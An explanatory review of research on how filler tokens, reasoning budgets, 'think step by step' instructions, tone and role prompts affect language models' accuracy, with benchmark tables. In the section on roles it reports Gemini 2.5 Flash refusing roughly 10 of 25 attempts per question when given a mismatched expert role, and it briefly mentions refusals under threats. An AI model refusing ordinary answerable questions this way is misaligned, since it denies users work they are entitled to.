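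Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later proved that an idealised transformer with enough filler can solve every problem in TC⁰ but no others. To solve problems outside TC⁰, the network has to repeat some of its layers, which adds depth. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that what these models can solve depends mainly on depth and numerical precision, and hardly at all on other design details.

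The theory implies that if a model writes 300 reasoning tokens with either a neutral prompt or one that asks for rigour, it has the same number of sequential steps available. The instruction adds a dozen or so tokens to the prompt, but the model processes these in parallel with the question, so they add no sequential steps. The rigour prompt can still raise accuracy if the model fills its 300 tokens with better steps, for instance by recording where the ball is instead of remarking that the game is tricky. If the only change is from "so" to "it follows that", the new words are filler at best.

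If a model must answer immediately, no wording can raise its accuracy above the limit for a single pass. But a trained model may be well below that limit, so the theory can't rule out a benefit from wording, and an experiment is needed to test for one.

### Filler in large language models

In early tests, filler did not improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues had a model print only dots before its answer, about as many as the reasoning would have needed, and it did no better than a model that answered directly. Pfau and colleagues, citing Lanham and others, report the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. At the time, these results suggested that commercial models could not use empty tokens.

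*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with overturning this view. In December 2025 Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American and Hungarian school contests. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model's reply already began with "Answer:", so it could not reason in text first. It solved 45.2% of the problems, and 51.1% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question. A paired test comparing the two conditions on the same questions gave $p = 4 \times 10^{-7}$. Either repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that printers use, had about the same effect as adding the numbers.

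There was an obvious alternative explanation. The prompt told the model that filler would follow "to give you extra space to process the problem", and this wording might have led the model to treat the question more seriously. Greenblatt therefore tried the filler without the announcement and the announcement without the filler:

| | No filler supplied | Filler supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Filler not announced | 45.2% | 50.4% |
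| Filler announced | 45.8% | 51.1% |

Supplying the filler raised accuracy by 5.2 points without the announcement and 5.3 points with it. The announcement added 0.6 points without the filler and 0.7 points with it. If the wording had caused the gain, the announcement alone should have produced most of it. Accuracy was again 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", which sounds discouraging.

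This is one of the cleanest separations of framing from computation in the literature. However, with 907 questions and one answer to each, a test would reliably detect an effect of about three points if the conditions differed on 10% of questions, so a small benefit from the announcement remains possible. The announcement also set no standard of rigour. Still, telling the model that it had extra room to work on the problem had little or no effect when it didn't have that room.

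Filler also raised accuracy above that of immediate answers by only about an eighth as much as reasoning did. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, the same model solved 90.6% of these problems.

### How much depends on the kind of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) extended the test to 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. The tasks were four-digit multiplication, counting variables in computer code, and arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, a longer version of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. Each task had 1,000 problems, and the paper reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table gives results for six of the models when the prompt included ten solved examples and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

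| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

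The study also reports a much larger figure than any of these, an apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could not start this model's reply for it, and when they asked it to produce filler, it wrote out explicit reasoning in about 90% of cases. They discarded those replies, which probably left an easier set of problems. They warn that the result may reflect this selection, so it should not count as evidence that filler improves accuracy.

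Different fillers of the same length did not work equally well, so the number of tokens was not all that mattered. Almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5 and none did harm, but counting helped most, and random tokens improved its accuracy on arithmetic but not on multiplication. The effects on Qwen3-235B varied more. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples but raised it when the prompt contained ten. Every kind of filler helped this model on the variable-counting task, but none helped on nested arithmetic, where it solved only about one problem in nine.

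Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from a change in the format of the reply rather than a loss of the ability to multiply. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, where it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems after ten examples. The first hundred or so tokens of a list of animals reduced this to zero. Lists of fruits and colours reduced it nearly as much, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points. With the word lists, the model stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs, a change that accuracy figures alone would not show. An instruction about style could easily cause a milder version of the same problem.

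Baherwani and colleagues also repeated the framing test. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication when the prompt mentioned the filler and 80.8% when it didn't. It scored 73.4% when the filler came before the question, close to its 71.8% with no filler. The model processes text from left to right, so it cannot use tokens that come before the question to work on the answer. This result therefore fits the idea that filler lets the model do more computation.

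### What happens inside the model

Brauer and colleagues looked for that computation directly in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is to solve a short system of equations, such as finding $3da - 79$ when $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

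The researchers then used the logit lens, a technique that converts the network's internal state at each layer and position into the token it most resembles. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the position of the answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to have given the model more positions in which to carry out its usual single pass. This matches the theory, although the evidence is a visual comparison on one task. A chain of four or five operations fits easily within the model's 60 or so layers, so a large gain from filler on this task does not contradict the limit on serial depth.

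Another experiment tested whether the model uses what it stores at the dots. The researchers took 500 pairs of questions that asked for a fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The questions in a pair differed only in the fact. The researchers replaced the model's internal states at the dots in one question with those from the other. This typically raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The states at the dots therefore influence the answer, but the model still relies heavily on other information.

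Filler can also raise accuracy without giving the model more computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading any of the text before them. On multiplication without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The blocked positions couldn't compute anything about the question because they couldn't read it, so this gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in what the rest of the network attends to. More computation probably explains much of the gain for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, but it shouldn't be assumed to be the cause whenever extra tokens help.

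### Thinking budgets

Reasoning tokens let a model compute in sequence as well as in parallel, so a larger thinking budget should improve accuracy more than filler tokens do. He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models on MATH and AIME problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop probably overstates how much the problems require written steps, because developers had trained these models to reason before answering. Nobody knows how accurate a model with different training could be on such problems in a single pass.

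On tasks where each step depends on the one before, a chain of reasoning that is slightly too short can be nearly useless. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write a fixed number of steps on the shuffling problem, and only those that wrote one step for each move solved it. When they gave the problem in words to open reasoning models and limited the length of the chain, the chain helped less and less as the number of moves grew. On competition mathematics, accuracy after they cut a chain short depended on how often the part they kept already stated the answer.

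Raising the length cap on ordinary reasoning has diminishing returns, because it helps mainly by letting more chains finish. At the accuracy rates Nie and colleagues measured for finished and unfinished chains on GSM8K, increasing the share that finish from 37% to 60% would add about 15 percentage points to accuracy, while increasing it from 97% to 100% would add two. Once every chain finishes, a higher cap has no effect. In practice the gains shrink less predictably, because the longest chains are usually on the hardest problems.

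To get past that point, the model has to keep reasoning after it would normally have stopped. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method they called budget forcing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. If the model generated its end-of-reasoning marker too soon, their software replaced the marker with the word "Wait", and the model often went on to recheck its work. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserted the marker early.

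Forcing the model to continue raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. On 30 questions, that is two more correct answers, too few to establish an improvement. Accuracy also leveled off as the researchers suppressed the ending more times, and the model could fall into repetitive loops. Budget forcing doesn't test the effect of computation alone, because adding "Wait" prompts the model to recheck what it has just written, which changes the content of the reasoning as well as its length.

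Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning models thought for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, and the question includes a probability about the variety of the fruit before asking how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to use the probability in their answer as they reasoned for longer. All the models also had more trouble staying focused on logic puzzles that require tracking many constraints as their reasoning grew longer. These results show that more computation does not reliably improve accuracy, even on problems with a single correct answer. However, the researchers chose the tasks to expose failures, so the results don't measure how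 common such failures are in ordinary mathematics.

Filler also helps only up to a point. Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens, levelled off, and then fell when the filler was very long. Greenblatt saw the same decline in several models. Filler contains no reasoning, so reasoning errors can't explain the decline. A long stretch of irrelevant text may make the question harder for the network to use.

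A higher effort setting leads the model to write a longer chain of thought, whereas a cap stops one that would have continued. Higher effort should help most on questions the model solves only some of the time, especially serial problems that it understands but abandons too early. If the model has misread the question, it may just elaborate the mistake for thousands more tokens.

An effort setting can also help test whether an instruction such as "be rigorous" improves accuracy only by lengthening the reasoning. If a neutral prompt at higher effort uses about as many tokens and produces equally accurate answers, there is no reason to think the request for rigour does more than add length.

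## Experiments that add an instruction to reason step by step

In 2022 models had no effort setting, so users who wanted reasoning before the answer had to ask for it in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases for this purpose on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They put each phrase right after the "A:" that begins the answer, so the model continued as if it had begun its reply with that phrase.

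| Opening phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
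| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The best phrase raised accuracy by 61 points. The single word "First," raised it almost as much, although it isn't an instruction to think or be careful. It probably worked because a sentence that begins with "First," usually introduces a sequence of steps.

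Phrases that sound more careful did no better than "step by step". "Logically" scored 4.2 points lower, a difference of 25 problems. With one answer per problem, a paired test on 600 problems would reliably detect a gap as small as about 3.6 points if the two phrases gave different results on 10% of the problems, or about 5.1 points if they did so on 20%. The order at the top of the table is therefore uncertain, but the table provides no evidence that asking for logic works better than asking for steps.

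The irrelevant remarks serve as a useful control because the model could still write before answering. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, so the opportunity to write was not enough by itself to improve it. The phrase that asked for steps and a wrong answer removed nearly the whole gain. If the model still wrote steps in that case, as seems likely, the loss came from the content of the reasoning. The table doesn't include output lengths, so it can't show how much of the difference between phrases came from extra computation.

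On other tasks, "Let's think step by step" helped most on those where the answer depends on a chain of intermediate results. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 31.3% to 52.4% on a task that involves tracking three shuffled objects. The instruction did not help on two sets of easier arithmetic problems that take only about one step.

Some of the other large gains came from the answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the scoring program probably often failed to find a usable answer when the phrase was absent. When the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The same change had little effect on the GSM8K result.

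Kojima and colleagues also added the phrase to prompts with eight worked examples. The phrase made little difference because the examples already led the model to reason. Accuracy went from 48.7% to 51.5% on GSM8K and from 93.0% to 92.8% on MultiArith.

### Which tasks benefit

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues pooled published results comparing chain of thought with direct answers. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 1,218 suitable comparisons in 110 of them. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

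These averages don't measure the effect of adding an instruction to an ordinary question, because the baseline was always a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues also point out that chain of thought uses more computation than answering directly. A fairer test would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for instance by combining the answers to several different prompts.

The researchers' own tests, on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. The largest gains for any one model were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while the instruction made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading. The researchers tried several wordings, found only slight differences between them, and chose prompts close to Kojima's and Wei's.

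On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from the instruction came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. An equals sign is a rough way to identify mathematics, and its presence depends partly on what the model wrote, but the result is hard to explain if the instruction made models more careful in general.

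The researchers then split the solution of a problem into planning and execution. In one example, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning means working out that 1.2 times the true number is 48, and execution means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40. The models wrote the plan as a short Python program for mathematics problems, or as logical formulas for deduction problems. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in steps, or a separate program computed the answer from the plan.

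On many datasets, models that wrote a plan and then answered immediately got less than half of the benefit. They needed to work through the steps too, and in most cases the separate program did this better than the models did. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by carrying out the calculation, as the theory of sequential steps suggests.

### Smaller gains on newer models

The instruction helps less when a model already writes out its reasoning. Meincke and colleagues measured this in June 2025, running each question 25 times under each prompt. Their 198 science questions are not formal reasoning tasks because they depend on scientific knowledge, though some also require calculation.

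Five of the eight models were not reasoning models. Of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.7 points higher on average with "Think step by step" than with a prompt that banned any explanation or thinking. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, at 4.4 points, and its gain was not statistically significant. The three reasoning models changed less: o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Their baseline prompt also told them not to think, but they probably reasoned in hidden text anyway. The instruction added 20% to 80% to their response times, or about 10 to 20 seconds.

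Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly on all 25 runs. The instruction lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on this measure by 17.2 points, even though its average rose. A small loss of reliability can cause a drop this large. A model that gets an easy question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but at 97% that chance is only 47%. The average matters more to someone who asks a question once, but the drop suggests that the instruction introduced occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right.

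Pushkin and colleagues ran a test closer to formal reasoning, using the school math problems in GSM8K. Their baseline prompt contained only the question and did not forbid reasoning. They compared it with starting the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", and with adding one to 16 human-written example solutions from the dataset to the prompt. The last column below gives each model's best result with example solutions.

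| Model | Question alone | Step-by-step phrase | Human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Llama gained 14.1 points from the phrase. It had opened with "16 liters" on the drink problem and calculated afterwards, so a phrase that puts the steps first should help it. Mathstral and Qwen usually wrote out their steps anyway and gained 2.3 points each. The researchers averaged ten runs, but they always took the model's most probable next token, so repeated runs without examples should give nearly the same answers. The two smaller gains are therefore about the smallest that a single pass through the 1,319 test problems could detect, although the fact that both models improved is some evidence of a real effect.

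Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by nearly ten points. The loss for Qwen is less clear. The paper's discussion gives Qwen's best score with examples as 83.4%, but its table includes a score of 87.6%, only one point below the score for the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model from the problem. The human solutions in GSM8K are also terse, so a model that imitates them may write out less of the calculation. Examples that the models had generated themselves lowered Mathstral's score much less and slightly raised Qwen's, which fits either explanation.

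A scoring problem almost hid these results. The dataset's solutions end with four hash marks and the final number, and the simplest scoring rule looks for that pattern. Given one example, Qwen scored 3.0% under this rule. When the researchers gave Qwen its own solutions back and asked for just the final number, it scored 86.9%. Qwen had solved most of the problems, but the rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of its outputs.

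With 16 examples, the score under the rule rose from 3.0% to 81.1% because the extra examples had taught the model where to put the hash marks. Accuracy measured by the more reliable method fell from 86.9% to 84.5%.

All three models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters. Their results show that the phrase helps less when a model reasons by default, but they are a poor guide to its effect on the much larger models that most people now use.

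### Models trained to reason

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (February 2026), Ma and Hewitt tested the phrase "think step-by-step" on four reasoning models. They used the MATH problems and two sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. The control prompt contained the question and instructions for the answer format, and the other prompt added the phrase. They also tested three of the models with the reasoning section forced to be empty.

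| Model | MATH, empty reasoning | MATH, reasoning | MATH, reasoning and phrase | Change on trivia from the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% | +1.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% | +1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.4% | 91.6% | +0.7 |

The phrase raised scores on both sets of factual questions for all four models, by an average of 0.8 points, but Ma and Hewitt report no such benefit for mathematics. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics, but not to reason well when recalling facts.

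GPT-5.2 is an exception to that summary. Its accuracy on MATH rose by 1.2 points, which was statistically significant in a paired test. Olmo's fell by 1.0, also significantly, and the other two changes were smaller. So the effect on mathematics seems to depend on the model and to be about a point at most. Reasoning itself raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the same problems by 55 points, while the instruction changed it by half a point.

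The smallest model did just as well with an empty reasoning section. It may have written the steps in its visible reply instead, which the condition allowed, so this result doesn't show that it could solve the problems without writing out steps.

Logic problems in ordinary prose give a similar result. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models in April 2026 on the American law-school admission test. The main set had 1,037 questions from ten past tests, 633 on logical reasoning and 404 on reading comprehension. Ku compared a prompt that just asked for the answer with two others. One told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score and had it identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong choice with explicit reasoning, and confirm its selection. The other told it to respond with only a letter.

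The three prompts produced no significant difference in overall accuracy for any model. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the plain question, 98.6% with the expert role and method, and 98.6% when it could print only a letter. The figures for Claude Opus 4 were 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Ku also tested whether the prompts' accuracies were equivalent to within two points, and they were for both models in every comparison.

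This result is less impressive because the scores were already high. GPT-5 could have gained at most 1.2 points. QwQ-32B is more informative because it had more room to improve. Its score rose only from 93.2% to 93.3% with the structured prompt, so the prompt removed almost none of its errors.

Two much smaller models, trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, scored 56.7% and 63.2% with the plain question, so they had plenty of room to improve. The structured prompt raised one model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the other's by 1.5. When Ku shuffled the answer choices, these models' results changed on at least a quarter of the questions. If switching prompts changed results as often, the test would reliably detect only effects of more than four points, so it can't rule out a modest benefit for weaker models.

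On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models had scored 53.2% with the plain question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt. The 17-point gap was statistically significant in that sample but disappeared on the 1,037 questions. A user who tries two prompts on a few dozen problems could easily become convinced, wrongly, that one is better.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a hint of harm, doing slightly worse on logical reasoning with the structured prompt. The drop had a $p$-value of 0.009, but Ku tested eight models on two kinds of question. With 16 tests, Holm's correction would require the smallest $p$-value to be below about 0.003, so the drop could well be due to chance.

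Switching the reasoning off had a clearer effect. Ku could do this for only two of the models:

| Model and question type | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Right only with it on | Right only with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 99.1% | 95.3% | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading | 98.5% | 95.8% | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 97.9% | 94.0% | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading | 97.8% | 97.5% | 5 | 4 |

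Across all the questions, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Claude's gain came entirely from logical reasoning questions, while GPT-5 also improved on reading questions. Both models already scored above 95% without reasoning, so they had little room to improve, but reasoning removed nearly three-quarters of GPT-5's errors. With separate reasoning turned off, the models may still have written some steps in their visible replies. If so, these figures understate the effect of reasoning.

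The letter-only prompt had no such effect, presumably because it shortened only the visible reply and left the hidden reasoning in place.

Past LSAT questions may have been in the models' training data, but the 77-question test came out after every model's training cutoff. Reasoning had a similar benefit on that test, raising GPT-5's score by 5.2 percentage points (four questions) and Claude's by 7.8 (six questions).

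The small models wrote out a full chain of thought in the same format as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 97.7%, but they still missed more than a third of the questions. In one case, a small model decided that an answer choice "seems like a necessary assumption" without noticing that the choice was about playing cards and the argument was about paper money. The missing link between the two was whether the cards were made of paper.

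### What developers now advise

The companies that make these models have mostly stopped recommending "think step by step". OpenAI now lists the guide that called the phrase unnecessary under its legacy products. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* include instructions to finish the work and check the result, but none to think in steps. The suggested starting effort setting is "medium".

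Higher reasoning effort can also lead to overthinking or worse output when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*. OpenAI tells developers to raise the effort setting only when their own tests show a measurable gain.

Much of the current advice is about lists of steps that a person writes for the model to follow, which differ from Kojima's phrase. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips*, an older guide, gives a mathematics example. The less effective prompt lists the steps (identify the variables, set up the equation, solve for *x*). The preferred one is an instruction to think about the problem "thoroughly and in great detail" and to try other methods if the first one fails. OpenAI likewise advises leaving out detailed steps for GPT-5.5 unless the exact path matters, because they can narrow the model's search or make its answers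 mechanical.

Google's *Thinking prompting guide* advises developers to begin with a general description of what they want and add explicit steps only if the first attempt fails. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* suggests combining the low thinking level with an instruction such as "think silently" to reduce reasoning when speed matters.

Of the experiments in this section, Ku's structured prompt comes closest to testing the advice against prescribing steps. It laid out a sensible method for logic questions, and strong models did about as well with it as without it. This supports the view that they don't need such a method, but not the stronger claim that it makes their answers less accurate. Ku did not test a general request such as "think thoroughly", which might have made just as little difference.

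Anthropic still suggests asking a model to think through a problem before it answers when its separate reasoning is turned off. Llama's 14-point gain on GSM8K shows why this can help a model that would otherwise start with the answer. But some newer Claude models may decline to write out their reasoning in the reply.

Anthropic and Google also recommend asking the model to check its answer. Anthropic claims that this catches errors "reliably, especially for coding and math", but gives no figures. Checking brought no such benefit in the chemistry experiment, but that experiment used a small model on a task where the model could not fully verify its answer. A check may well help more with an equation, where the model can substitute the solution back in to see whether it works.

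Anthropic makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which tends to verify its work without being asked. The company advises developers to remove old instructions to check, because they can make that model verify too much and use extra tokens. A request for a check is probably most useful when it leads a model to do work it would otherwise have skipped, which is also why "step by step" helped Llama.

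## Experiments that change only tone or role

An insult, a compliment or a sentence such as "You are an expert in math" gives a model little or no information about how to solve a problem. If such wording made answers more accurate, a rigorous-sounding prompt might improve accuracy through its tone alone. Researchers have tested this with polite and rude prompts, threats, flattery, and roles ranging from professor to toddler.

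### Politeness and rudeness

Dobariya and Kumar reported in *Mind Your Tone* (October 2025) that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, and put each one to GPT-4o in five tones. One very polite prompt began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude prompt began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral prompt had no such opening. All the prompts told the model to reply with only a letter. The table gives the average of ten runs and the results when they repeated the test in February 2026.

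| Tone | First test | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The four-point gap in the first test amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar compared the ten scores for one tone with the ten for another and got very small $p$-values. Every run used the same 50 questions, so repeated runs can show that GPT-4o scores higher on those questions with these particular openings, but not that rudeness helps on other questions. Suppose the rude opening corrected two answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would go in the same direction half the time.

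The neutral prompt beat the very polite one in the first test ($p = 0.0024$) but lost to it in the second ($p = 0.023$). OpenAI may have altered the model between the tests. Even so, despite the small $p$-values, neither result shows a lasting advantage for either tone.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used some of the same openings on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and averaged ten answers to each question. They then compared tones across questions, which is the better way to test whether an effect would carry over to new questions. The very rude prompt did worse than a neutral or very polite one in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five.

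The differences were small, however, with 50 of the 54 comparisons between tones below two percentage points. Four comparisons were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law, but chance alone would produce about three at the 5% level. The test included no mathematics, and no single comparison was significant in the nearest subjects, which were anatomy, astronomy and biology.

### Threats and flattery

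A larger follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar (May 2026), also titled *Mind Your Tone*, used 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects. It added two more extreme tones, flattering and threatening. The flattering prompts included "Your wisdom and logic are beyond question", and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
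|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Flattery did not significantly help any of the four models, and it lowered Flash Lite's accuracy by ten points. That model gave nearly the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested its results across questions. Flattery, threats and extreme rudeness all lowered its accuracy significantly compared with the neutral prompt, even after Holm's correction. This is better evidence that tone can affect accuracy than anything in the 50-question tests, though the effect was to reduce it.

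The tests for the other three models again compared results across runs, so the smaller differences may not hold on other questions. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 11 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. Some of GPT-5 nano's loss could come from refusals, if the model classified threats as a sign of misuse.

The follow-up reports some results for logic and mathematics separately. Formal logic and high-school mathematics were among the five subjects, out of 57, where tone made the most difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with gaps of 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tones. Each subject had ten questions, so these gaps amount to about two questions. Even if tone had no effect, chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of seven tones, and the largest gaps among 57 subjects would be bigger still. Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that ten questions are too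 few to support general conclusions.

### Expert and ignorant roles

Guides to prompting often recommend giving the model a role. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), at the Wharton business school, tested this advice on six models in *Playing Pretend*, asking each question 25 times per prompt. They reused the 198 science questions from the 2025 test of "Think step by step", which some of them had also worked on, and added 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field.

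No expert role reliably improved accuracy on the science questions, even when the field matched the question. On the other set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved significantly. All five expert roles helped it, and the engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 points. That set covered only three subjects, so at least two of the roles matched none of them, and the expertise probably didn't cause the gain.

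Roles that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse when given the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. A few odd results are to be expected among dozens of comparisons, and the researchers regard this one as a quirk of that model.

Such roles can change the task as well as the tone, since a model playing a toddler might reasonably give a toddler's answer. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from the wrong field, it refused to answer in about 10 of 25 attempts per question, usually giving lack of expertise as the reason. The baseline system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question, already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment tests the effect of more specific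 praise.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, 11 of them in mathematics or logic, including GSM8K, MATH and logic-grid puzzles. Hand-written roles such as "You are an expert in math" had a small positive effect on average, but it was not statistically significant. The average also covers subjects such as law and history.

Roles that another model wrote for each question did produce a significant gain when they were specific enough. For a problem about remainders, the role might be "You are an expert in modular arithmetic." That tells the model which branch of mathematics to use, so the gain could come from a hint about the content of the reasoning.

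Telling models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points with the worst of several names or colours. The typical drop was smaller, but the results are still a reason to compare an expert role with an irrelevant role as well as with no role.

### A mathematician's role on mathematics

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of giving a model the role of a mathematician, in *PerMix-RLVR*. They gave models 16 different roles on 500 MATH problems and tested each role five times. The table shows nine of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open model without special training in long reasoning.

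| Role | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Master carpenter | 72.6% |
| High-school student | 72.6% |
| PhD graduate | 72.6% |
| Clever and witty | 72.2% |
| Mathematical expert | 71.8% |
| Lawyer | 71.8% |
| Skeptic who gives thorough justifications | 71.3% |
| Kindergartener | 70.8% |
| Dumb and lazy | 67.5% |

Fifteen of the 16 roles scored within two points of each other. The mathematician did slightly worse than the carpenter, although the mathematician's prompt also asked for "precision and clarity". The skeptic's prompt was the most similar to an instruction to be rigorous, since it asked the model to challenge assumptions and justify its answers thoroughly, but the skeptic did no better than the others. The "dumb and lazy" role scored lower, but its prompt also asked for answers "without much effort or detail", so the model may have done worse because it reasoned less.

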